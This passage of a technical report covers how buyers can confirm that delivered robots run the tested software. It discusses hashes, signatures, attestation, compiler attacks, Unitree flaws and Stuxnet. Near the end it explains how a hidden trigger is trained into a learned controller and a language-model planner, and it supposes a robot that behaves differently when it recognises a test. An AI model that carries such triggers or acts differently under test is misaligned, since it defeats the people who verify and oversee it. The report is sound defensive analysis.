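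These checks might not have prevented the crashes. The pilots in the simulator evaluated the stronger version, but the NTSB found that Boeing had simulated only the stabiliser's movement, without the faulty sensor or the several cockpit alarms that the same fault sets off. No version record would reveal that flaw in the test conditions. Better records would, however, have given the FAA's engineers a chance to ask about the larger limit. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. A robot maker's assurance that it followed its own process is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how that process handles changes.

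### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete. Nobody retested it. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Setting the flag to "yes" activated the new function on servers with the new code, but activated Power Peg on servers with the old code. A technician copied the new code to the servers but missed one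 of the eight.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

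Comparing the installed files on all eight servers would have taken seconds and revealed the one that differed. Checking only two servers at random would have had a 75% chance of missing it. More testing of the new code would not have helped, because the code worked. The SEC also found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that said "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

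A warehouse with eight robots faces the same risk if its central computer sends them short coded commands. Suppose command 7 means "slow down, people ahead" in the new software but meant "resume normal speed" in the old. A robot that missed the update would speed up when the other seven slowed down, even though each version had worked properly in its own tests.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that nearly half a million vehicles were affected.

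The method was simple because the official test procedure was predictable. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of inputs the software used, which included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. A car under test runs on rollers, so its wheels turn at road speed while nobody steers. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen disclosed that the cars had a second calibration, or set of engine-control values, intended to run only during certification tests.

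The cars on sale contained this test mode too, so comparing their software with that of a tested car would have shown no difference. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed it by analysing emissions in ordinary driving in 2014, and their results led the regulators to demand an explanation. A complete list of settings would also have helped, because an inspector who sees two calibrations can ask when each one runs.

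A robot could recognise a test hall from its map, the name of the wireless network or the mannequins that stand in for people. A developer with no intent to deceive might write a cautious mode to protect the testers, have it start automatically in the test hall, and forget about it. Testers can look for such a mode by changing one cue at a time, for example by loading a different map in the same hall, and checking whether the robot's stopping distance changes.

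Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, cites the Volkswagen case when discussing makers who might hide unethical behaviour in a robot. Winfield thinks that "no technical steps" would reduce this risk, but that reputational damage is a deterrent. That seems too pessimistic, because the road measurements uncovered Volkswagen's software, even though they could not stop the company from installing it, and makers who expect such measurements have less reason to cheat.

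### Small changes and version records in robots

Winfield also describes an experiment by his colleague Dieter Vanderelst with two NAO robots, a small humanoid model. One stood in for a human, while the other calculated which outcome would be most desirable for that human and acted to bring it about. Reversing the sign of a single calculated value made the helpful robot aggressive. The experiment shows that a robot can behave in the opposite way to the tested one even when very little of its code differs. It doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, because the change was made deliberately in a laboratory.

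Owners need a record of which software version a robot runs so they can tell whether a recall applies to it. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 driverless cars because they might hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The recall covered Waymo's fifth-generation driving system with software released before 7 November 2024. The fault was in the software itself, whereas the one at Knight was an installation mistake.

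### Identifying the tested configuration

To tie test evidence to one robot, the maker first lists everything that can affect the robot's behaviour. Part of this can be a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the programs and libraries in a product, usually with versions and suppliers. Makers use these lists mainly to find components with known security holes or restrictive licences, so the lists may leave out settings, maps and learned weights. The buyer should ask the maker to list those too.

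DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021), in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, warn that evaluating only one level of a system can leave gaps. Their example is INTEGRITY, an operating-system kernel with a very high security rating. The evaluators examined only the software, in a configuration with a particular processor and expansion card, and did not cover device drivers or applications. A robot maker could truthfully advertise a kernel with that rating even if the rest of the robot had little in common with the evaluated system.

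For the warehouse robot, the list might look like this:

| Component | What to record | Must it match the tested robot exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller program | Version and hash | Yes |
| Braking settings | Values and hash | Yes |
| Weights of the person detector | Version and hash | Yes |
| Scanner and motor-drive firmware | Version and hash | Yes |
| Camera calibration | Values and hash | No, every camera needs its own |
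| Warehouse map | Date and hash | No, it depends on the building |
| Brakes, tyres and scanner | Part and serial numbers | The part numbers must match |

When an exact match is impossible, the maker can state a permitted range and show that the tests covered it. For example, the camera calibration might have to fall within certain limits, and every aisle on the map might have to be at least as wide as the narrowest one tested.

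The hash in this table identifies a file. It is a number of fixed length that a cryptographic hash function calculates from a file of any size. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Two files could in principle share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible hashes and nobody has published a way to find two files with the same one. Researchers have found such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so it is worth checking which function the maker used.

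The maker can list the hashes of all the files and calculate the hash of that list. The resulting number identifies the entire software configuration and fits on the front page of a test report. Testers should calculate it at the start and end of a test campaign, because engineers often adjust a robot between tests. If they changed the braking settings after 2,000 of the 3,000 encounters, only the last 1,000 count directly as tests of the delivered robot. If none of those 1,000 led to contact, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 219 contacts a year, compared with 73 for 3,000 encounters without contact.

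### Building the program again from source

A hash can show that two installed programs are identical, but not that either was built from particular source code, because compiling produces a different file. Anyone with the source code can check this by building the program again on a separate computer and comparing its hash with the installed program's.

Rebuilding the tested source code and comparing the result with the software on the delivered robot works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file. Many builds are not reproducible, because a compiler may insert the date or a folder name, or the build system may combine files in an order that varies between runs. Developers can remove these differences, though it takes patience. Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of software packages,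 has made most of them reproducible.

If the hashes match, the delivered program came from the source code that engineers reviewed or proved correct. The match does not show that the compiler worked correctly, since two computers with the same faulty compiler will build the same faulty program. A mismatch needs investigation before anyone draws a conclusion, because the cause may be only a different build date.

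Repeating the training can rarely confirm which data produced a robot's learned weights. Training involves random choices, and small rounding differences between processors can add up, so a second run on the same data normally produces different weights. The buyer can confirm that the delivered weights are the tested ones, but usually has to take the maker's word for which data produced them.

### Signing the release and reading the hashes back

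The maker should then sign the release. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The maker creates the signature by combining the hash of the release with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since.

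A valid manufacturer's signature does not show that anyone tested the software. The old program on Knight Capital's eighth server was genuine Knight software and could have passed a signature check. The test laboratory should therefore sign its own statement containing the hash of the configuration it tested. The buyer can then check both signatures and compare that hash with the hash of the delivered robot's configuration.

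The last step is to read the hashes from the delivered robot. A technician should do this after the installer has finished, because a check at the factory would miss a wrong settings file copied at the warehouse. The technician should check every robot, as the eighth server shows.

The robot's own software normally calculates the hashes, so altered software could return the expected numbers. The technician can instead remove the robot's storage and read it on another computer, but this is laborious. Another option is attestation, in which the robot's hardware produces a signed report of which software was loaded.

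Hardware has no hash that could confirm it matches the tested version. Two sets of brake pads with the same part number can grip differently, perhaps because a supplier has changed the material. Measuring a few stops with a full load on each delivered robot would reveal a large difference within half an hour. These stops are meant to detect such differences and would not establish a low contact rate.

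### One changed braking setting

Suppose the controller calculates when to brake from a setting called the assumed deceleration. The maker tested the robot with a value of 2 m/s², which the brakes achieve with a full load. The installer then copies the settings file from a lighter model, where the value is 3 m/s².

Comparing hashes reveals the mistake immediately. The SHA-256 hash of a file containing only the digit 2 begins with d4735e3a265e, while the hash of a file containing only the digit 3 begins with 4e07408562be. A real settings file would be longer, but changing one digit would alter its hash just as thoroughly.

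On the warehouse floor, at 1.5 m/s and with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the tested robot reacts when a person is 1.01 m away, but the delivered robot doesn't react until the person is 0.825 m away. The delivered robot travels 0.45 m before it begins to brake, which leaves 0.375 m. Its brakes still achieve only 2 m/s², so it hits a person standing in its path at about 0.87 m/s.

The engineer now has to work out which evidence still applies:

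| Evidence | Still valid for the delivered robot? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 encounters without contact | No | The robot reacts about 19 cm later |
| Proof of the stopping rule | No | It assumes that the brakes achieve the value in the file |
| Measurements of braking on each floor and load | Yes | The setting does not affect the brakes themselves |
| Tests of whether the scanner detects people | Yes, if testers recorded detection separately | The setting does not affect the scanner |
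| Tests of whether the load stays in place | Probably | The robot brakes later, but no harder |

A mismatched hash shows only that something in the file has changed. A new comment or an extra space would alter the hash, as would a dangerous braking value. If every harmless difference sets off a long investigation, staff will soon approve mismatches without checking them. The maker can reduce this work by recording which tests depend on which settings, as Boeing needed to do for the MCAS limit.

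A change in the opposite direction, from 3 to 2, would make the robot brake earlier, so an engineer could reasonably argue that a clean record of encounters carries over to the new setting. But the old tests would also not show whether the robot now stops so often in a narrow aisle that it blocks the way.

### When a supplier withholds the source code

Suppliers often refuse to hand over source code because it contains trade secrets or belongs to someone else. The robot's maker may not have the source code for the scanner's firmware. The buyer can still make the most important comparison, which is whether the delivered file is the tested one. The supplier can provide the hash of the installed file for this check without revealing how the program works.

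If the supplier keeps its source code secret, the buyer cannot confirm that the program was built from the code the supplier says it reviewed. An independent laboratory can check this under a confidentiality agreement. It inspects the source code, builds the program on its own computers and publishes only its conclusions and the program's hash. If the supplier fears leaks, the laboratory can work at the supplier's offices, as long as it brings its own compiler and chooses which version to build. The buyer must trust the laboratory, but a laboratory with many customers has more to lose from a false report than from one the supplier dislikes.

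If the supplier refuses this as well, the buyer can limit how much depends on the closed program. A small proved braking program can override a closed controller, just as it can override an unproved learned one. Alternatively, the warehouse could keep people out of the aisles while the robot is moving. For a closed scanner, the buyer could add a second scanner from a different supplier and check whether the two disagree.

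The buyer should reject a claim of verification if the company withholds the evidence and provides no hash of the program, because nobody outside the company can then tell which program the claim is about.

### Testing robots bought on the open market

A maker that supplies robots for testing can choose good ones or prepare them specially. A tester can avoid this by buying robots through an ordinary dealer without revealing the purpose. The tester can then read the hashes, measure the stopping distance and compare the results with the maker's report.

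Such tests are good at finding large, common differences. Volkswagen's cars exceeded the limit by so much that measurements on a few vehicles were enough to raise questions. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that, after the discovery, the EPA told carmakers it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, the legal term for such software. A carmaker that doesn't know what these evaluations involve will find it harder to write software that recognises them.

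Rare differences are much harder to find. If the delivered version would touch people ten times a year instead of once, the tester would still have about a 66% chance of seeing no contact in 3,000 encounters. The tester could tell from the hashes that the version was different, which is one reason to read them before starting any expensive tests.

The number of robots checked also matters. If a tester buys five at random and all five match the tested configuration, up to 45% of the robots on sale could still differ, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 5% differ, the tester would need 59 matching robots. Both figures assume that the robots were chosen at random. If a factory loads the wrong file for a week, most of the affected robots will go to the same few customers, so a tester who buys from one dealer may get only affected robots or none. A buyer of eight robots learns more by checking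 all eight than by reading about someone else's sample.

### Exact copies of a fault

Matching hashes prove that the robot has the same files that were tested, including any faults in them. The Patriot battery at Dhahran would have failed in the same way even if every file on it had matched the tested release, because the release contained the clock error. If the warehouse robot's scanner program occasionally combined a new direction with an old distance during the tests, every robot with a correct copy of the program will do so too.

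The same is true of a backdoor, a hidden way to gain access to a system or change its behaviour. If someone hides one in the controller before the tests begin, the testers will record the hash of a program that already contains it. The maker will sign that program in good faith, and the technician at the warehouse will find that the hashes match. Rebuilding the program from source can expose code that someone added during the original build, but if the backdoor is in the source code, the second build will contain it too.

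## Malware and undisclosed functions in the robot's software

Malware is software written to act against the interests of a computer's owner. Ordinary faults occur whenever the conditions for them arise, whether or not anyone is testing, but whoever writes malware can choose when it acts. The malware can check the date, the robot's location or its hours in service, and do nothing until the robot has left the test hall.

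Suppose someone plants a program in the warehouse robot that switches off the stopping rule after 6,000 encounters. The robot passes all 3,000 test encounters. A new robot with the same program then works safely for its first 30 days in the warehouse and starts hitting people on the thirty-first. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 0.1% for the probability of contact, but that limit holds only if the probability stays the same. Here it jumps from almost zero to almost one. Longer tests would not solve this, because whoever planted the program could have chosen 60,000 encounters instead.

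Malware can also falsify what the robot reports. Suppose it raises the top speed to 2.1 m/s while the log still shows 1.5 m/s. With the warehouse's delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s², the robot now needs 2.10 m to stop instead of 1.20 m. If it still reacts at 1.2 m, it hits a person standing in its path at about 1.6 m/s, which is above its intended top speed. Someone with a stopwatch could detect the change, because the robot would cover a 21-metre aisle in 10 seconds instead of 14. Measurements from outside the robot can therefore expose such malware, but only if someone takes them while it is active.

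### Stuxnet's normal readings

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It reached roughly 100,000 computers but did no physical damage through nearly all of them, because it acted only when it found a particular type of industrial controller connected to particular equipment. A laboratory that ran an infected computer without that equipment would therefore have seen no physical damage.

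One version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves on the centrifuges to raise the pressure inside. A later version sped up the rotors by raising the motors' frequency from about 1,064 to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, and about four weeks later slowed them almost to a standstill. It also altered the software that engineers used to inspect the controller, so they saw the original program without the added instructions. Outside analysts have estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges broke.

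A robot's operator, like a centrifuge's, relies on a controller that both drives the motors and supplies the readings on the screen.

### Weaknesses that would let someone plant malware

News reports about hacked robots often confuse three findings: a weakness that somebody could use to plant malware, an undisclosed function that the maker shipped, and malware running on a customer's robot. An owner needs a software fix for a weakness and an explanation from the maker for an undisclosed function. A robot running malware should stop work immediately.

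Most of the published research concerns weaknesses. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, took control of an ABB factory robot arm in a laboratory through flaws in its controller's software. They could make the arm stray slightly from its programmed path, enough to spoil a product, by changing the settings that correct its movements. They also showed that an attacker could change the robot's status on the operator's screen, so that someone might approach a dangerous robot believing it was safe.

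More recent work has focused on Unitree, a Chinese maker of relatively cheap four-legged and humanoid robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes UniPwn, a weakness that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which all used the same secret keys to protect their Bluetooth set-up. Anyone within range who knew the keys could gain full control. Makris warned that an attacker could plant a program that starts whenever the robot does, sends out data and blocks new firmware. An infected robot could also infect others nearby.

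Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

In February 2026, Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* disclosed two more weaknesses in the Go2, which he had found with a researcher known as Ruikai. In their demonstration, planted malware lay dormant in the robot until someone pressed a particular combination on the handheld controller, so a tester who never pressed it would have seen an ordinary Go2. According to Spider's Web's *Edward Warchocki to idealny szpieg. Luka pokazuje, jakie ryzyko stwarzają chińskie roboty* (2026), Unitree told the researchers that version V1.1.13 contained the fixes, but one weakness may remain in the educational model.

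On 27 August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two weaknesses in the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that Unitree lists as a separate model. Each gave an attacker full control of the computer that runs the motors, cameras and speaker, in firmware up to version 1.5.2. An attacker needed to be on the robot's network to use the first (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-76639*, 2026), but only within Bluetooth range to use the second, with no pairing or password (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-76640*, 2026). INCIBE is Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and the CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of security flaws.

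*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's list of possible consequences, which includes disabled collision detection and altered movement software in a robot weighing about 40 kilograms. Laflamme also showed that one infected G1 could infect another, but he tested this on only two robots in one room.

Press accounts disagree about whether Unitree has fixed these weaknesses, partly because the Bluetooth attack depended on an online service as well as on the robot's firmware. The service gave a robot's secret key to any Unitree account holder without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026, before the disclosure. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that someone who already had the key or an account linked to that robot could still carry out the attack.

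It is less clear whether a firmware update fixes the weaknesses. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any release fixed either one. The Russian magazine Xakep reported on 2 September that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but it was unclear whether users could get them. Fakti's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* stated that Unitree had already released initial updates. The latest account, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), cites Laflamme as saying that firmware 1.5.5.0 came out on 1 September and reportedly blocks the attack, although he has not checked it. An owner should therefore install at least that version and regard the fix as likely but unconfirmed.

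Unitree handled this report better than the earlier one. It paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward, and he described the collaboration as close to ideal. A maker's response to such reports is useful evidence for buyers, since researchers will probably find more flaws in any robot this complex. Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a new database with 255 robot-specific records of security flaws. Only 127 of them, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have fixes that nobody recorded.

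### Functions the maker did not disclose

The clearest example of an undisclosed function is in the Unitree Go1, a robot dog released in 2021. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers in Texas, describes a remote-access service that started automatically when the robot was turned on. Unitree, or anyone with the right access key, could use it to take full control of a connected robot and reach other computers on the owner's network. The documentation that came with the robot did not mention the service, and owners had no chance to accept or refuse it.

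Unitree denied that this was a backdoor. In a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company wrote that it had not hidden the files, since any owner could log in and see them. It said that the service let customers operate the robot remotely, that an online service agreement mentioned the risks, and that the Go1 was offline unless its owner connected it. Unitree changed the access key on 24 March 2025 and closed the service on 29 March.

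Makris and Finisterre, who found the service, could not tell whether Unitree intended to spy on its customers. Makris told Axios that the cause might just be "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming" (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). Unitree's explanation may well be true, but it does little to help a buyer. Leaving a file where owners can find it by searching the robot's computer is not the same as telling them about the function, and a thief could do just as much harm with the service whatever Unitree had intended.

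The evidence about data transmission from the G1 is more mixed. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) recorded ten minutes of the robot's network traffic on 9 September 2025. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes to outside servers without notifying the operator. The reports contained the battery's state, the robot's orientation, each joint's torque and temperature, and a list of running services.

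The paper calls the G1 a "covert surveillance node", which is stronger than this evidence supports. The researchers found software that could stream sound and video, but they acknowledge that their limited inspection did not confirm that either left the robot. They also measured about 1.03 megabits per second on the connection to the main server. The 300-second reports would average only about 120 bits per second, so they account for almost none of that traffic if the rate was sustained. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a short burst or from data the researchers did not identify. A longer recording could help settle this. Mayoral-Vilches also founded Alias Robotics, whose security software the paper promotes.

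Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports Unitree's reply of 29 September 2025. The company said that its robots go online only if customers connect them, and may then send basic information such as the serial number and health status to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. "Health status" could cover battery and joint temperatures, but few buyers would guess that the robot sends a report every five minutes. Unitree's account of where the data go also conflicts with that of the researchers, who describe the servers as Chinese infrastructure.

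None of these researchers reported finding malware that someone else had planted in a customer's robot. Rescana, a security company, found no evidence that criminals or state-backed groups had used the 2026 G1 weaknesses, despite announcing "active exploitation" in its headline. The Go1 case is less certain, because Unitree wrote that hackers had used the stolen access key to change data and programs in users' machines. However, Unitree named no victims and may have been describing the researchers' own demonstration. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that customers' robots are free of malware, because few owners can check.

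### Thompson's compiler

An inspector can look for hidden functions by reading the source code. Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, explained in a famous lecture why this is not enough. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built the argument in stages:

1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code. It is therefore possible for a program to pass on part of itself in whatever it produces.
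2. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and use the old version to compile the new one. The installed compiler can then contain knowledge that is missing from its source code. For example, a programmer first has to tell a compiler that the symbol \v stands for character number 11. Once she has compiled that version, she can replace the 11 in the source code with \v, because the installed compiler already knows what it means. Every later version inherits the number, although it no longer appears in the source.
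3. Someone could alter a compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords and adds a secret password to it. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the password program's source code, but could still find the alteration in the compiler's.
4. A second alteration removes that clue. It makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, the attacker can restore the original source code.

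The source code for the password program and the compiler is now clean, but compiling it with the installed compiler produces compromised versions of both. If the target were the warehouse robot's braking program, neither proving its source code correct nor rebuilding it with the altered compiler would reveal the extra instructions.

The trick is harder to sustain than it may seem, because the altered compiler must keep recognising source code as programmers rewrite it. But simpler attacks on compilers have succeeded. In 2015, many developers in China downloaded an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which inserted malware into their iPhone apps. The altered Xcode did not reproduce itself, but the developers would not have found the malware in their own source code.

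### Wheeler's answer

Two compilers usually translate the same source code into different machine instructions even when neither has been tampered with, so checking one against the other by directly comparing their output doesn't show whether either is compromised. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, solved this problem by compiling twice.

Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T a compiler from another supplier. A should reproduce itself exactly when it compiles s. The check then works as follows:

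1. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, B. Its machine instructions differ from A's, because T translated them, but B should behave as A does because both come from s.
2. Compile s again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been altered, A and B translate code by the same rules. They must then produce the same output from s, so C is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's alterations, T will not have copied them into B, so C is a clean compiler that differs from A.

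T may contain faults or even malware, as long as it translates s correctly and lacks the alterations in A. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers in matching ways. The comparison also requires reproducible builds. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used collection of compilers, and showed that it exposed a Lisp compiler deliberately altered in the way Thompson described.

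A match under Wheeler's method shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read that code for backdoors, but the match makes reading it worthwhile again.

Buyers of warehouse robots are unlikely to do any of this themselves, but they can ask the maker which compiler it used and whether anyone has checked that compiler this way.

### Secure start-up and attestation

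Even if the compiler inserts no hidden code, someone may replace the program after installation. Secure start-up limits this risk. When the robot is switched on, its processor first runs a small program that the chip's manufacturer built permanently into the hardware. That program checks the maker's digital signature on the next program before running it. Each program checks the one after it in the same way, up to the controller, and the robot does not start if any signature is wrong.

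Secure start-up checks that the programs have the maker's valid signature, but not which version they are. To keep out old releases with known weaknesses, the chip should store the number of the oldest version it will accept.

Attestation can identify the version. A security chip holds a number, R, that other programs cannot set directly. Before a program starts, the previous program calculates its hash, h, and sends it to the security chip, which updates R:

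R_new = H(R_old ‖ h)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins the two numbers end to end. Changing any program in the sequence changes the final R. Malware that starts later cannot remove its own hash, because an earlier program has already added it.

To check the robot, the warehouse's computer sends it a random number. The security chip signs this number together with R, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The computer then compares R with the value the test laboratory published. Without the random number, malware could replay an earlier correct report, as Stuxnet replayed normal readings.

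The settings file with the wrong braking value would change R only if the maker included settings in the sequence, so buyers should ask which files R covers.

### Keeping the brakes separate from the network

Secure start-up and attestation help keep malware out, but they do not limit what it can do once it is in. In the G1, the computer that Laflamme took over both handles Bluetooth set-up and runs the motors, so a mistake in the set-up software was enough to give him control of the robot's movement.

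The warehouse robot could instead have a separate braking processor with its own wiring to the laser scanner and the brakes. The networked computer would plan routes and request speeds, and the braking processor would pass a request to the motors only if the stopping rule allowed it. An attacker who controlled the networked computer could still send the robot to the wrong aisle or park it across a fire exit, but the robot would stop for people. HACMS used similar separation to protect its helicopter's flight controls.

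An attacker can easily undermine the separation if the networked computer can install firmware on the braking processor or change its settings. The braking processor also has to calculate the distance to a person from its own scanner data instead of accepting a figure from the networked computer. A buyer can check the separation by asking the maker to list every command and file that the braking processor accepts from outside.

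For robots without such a design, owners have to limit access. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree owners should connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and switch off Bluetooth. An isolated network helps only if attackers cannot join it. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a weakness in the Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics for armed forces and security teams. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch through its cameras and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. INCIBE, which published the weakness, had received no report of a fix.

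### Protected messages in ROS 2

Many robots use ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, to carry messages between their programs. By default, any program that can reach the robot's internal network can send messages, including speed commands. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's internal messages, which use the same underlying technology, were unencrypted.

ROS 2 has security features that developers must switch on. They give each program a certificate that proves its identity and a signed permission file that lists the channels it may use, and they can also encrypt messages. With these features, the warehouse robot's motor program can reject a speed command from an intruder's laptop. But they do not help if malware has taken over the navigation program, which has permission to send speed commands.

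Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, tested whether these features work as intended. They wrote a formal model of the communication process, ran a model checker on it and found four weaknesses, which they confirmed on simulated and physical robots. An attacker could use them to steal information or gain permissions that the developers had not granted. For example, a program could keep using an old permission file after its owner had withdrawn the rights in it.

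All four weaknesses were in the security features themselves, so a buyer needs more than a statement that a robot "uses secure ROS 2". The maker should be able to name the version and explain how it withdraws a program's permissions.

### Attacks that these defences do not stop

Secure start-up and attestation cover the programs that the robot loaded when it was switched on. If an attacker later breaks into the navigation program while it is running, the security chip's report will still contain the correct start-up measurements. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1 took over a running program in this way. Restarting the robot removes malware that exists only in working memory, but the attacker can return through the same weakness.

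Planted files can also survive a restart. The program in the Go2 demonstration exploited a feature that lets owners write their own routines, which makers can't sign in advance. A warehouse that doesn't need this feature could ask the maker to remove it.

Attestation also depends on a trustworthy chip. Thompson observed that his trick would work in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, where it would be even harder to detect. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues describe a processor they built with a tiny hidden circuit that stored a little electrical charge each time a rare event occurred. If the event occurred often enough in a short time, the circuit gave an attacker full control. Ordinary tests of the chip would be very unlikely to activate it. Chips can also have accidental flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's researchers found one, since patched,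 in Caliptra, an open-source design for security chips. A buyer cannot inspect chips at this level and has to rely on the manufacturers. A second braking processor from a different supplier would reduce the risk that a single altered chip could disable the brakes.

Attackers can make malware look genuine if they obtain the key that a company uses to protect its software. Stuxnet's creators signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so Windows accepted those parts as legitimate. Robot makers can also fail to protect their keys. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, attackers could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's firmware updates and alter an update in a way that the robot might still trust. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree offered on 26 February 2026, although INCIBE's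 *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) adds that nobody had yet published a way to get altered firmware through the update process.

If someone steals the warehouse robot maker's private key, secure start-up will accept any malware the thief signs. Attestation can still expose the malware, because it changes R to a value that is not on the test laboratory's list. The maker can make theft harder by keeping the key in a device that signs software without revealing the key, and by requiring two employees to approve each release.

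## Hidden triggers in learned controllers

A supplier who trains the robot's learned controller can put a backdoor into its weights before anyone tests or signs them, so every hash will still match. Unlike a thief who steals the maker's signing key, the supplier doesn't have to get altered software onto the robot afterward.

The input that activates such a backdoor is its trigger. It may be a word in an instruction, an object in front of the camera or a pattern of pixels. Suppose the warehouse robot's person detector fails to detect anyone standing beside a purple crate. The test hall contains no purple crates, so the robot completes its 3,000 encounters without touching anyone. If somebody later leaves a purple crate in an aisle, the robot could hit a person standing beside it.

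### How training creates a trigger

A training program uses examples that each pair an input with the desired output. It adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average error over all the examples. If a few per cent of them pair a purple crate with "nobody there", the error is lowest when the network matches the paired output for both these and the ordinary examples. A large network can usually do both, so it performs normally whenever the crate is absent.

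A single unit in a network can act as a hidden trigger. Let a, b and c each be 1 if earlier layers have detected a certain colour, edge or texture, and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs a + b + c − 2.5 if that is positive, and zero if it is not. With two or fewer of the features present, the sum is at most −0.5, so the unit outputs zero and the network calculates exactly what it would without the unit. With all three, the unit outputs 0.5. If the next layer multiplies this by −10, the score for "person" falls by 5 and the robot drives on.

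An inspector reading source code might find a line that checks for a purple crate and ask why it is there. In a network's weights, she would find the same check only as 1, 1, 1, −2.5 and −10 among billions of other numbers, with no labels for the inputs. A unit that outputs zero most of the time is not necessarily suspicious, because many units in a sound network respond only to rare, harmless things. Training also often spreads a behaviour over many units, so there may be no single suspicious unit to find.

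### A trigger word in a household robot

Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns an instruction such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. In *MuTRAP* (2025, presented at the IROS robotics conference in 2026), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues planted backdoors in such planners. They put the backdoor in the soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts a general model to one robot's tasks, and left the language model itself unaltered. In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Rakin, one of the Binghamton University researchers, points out that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.

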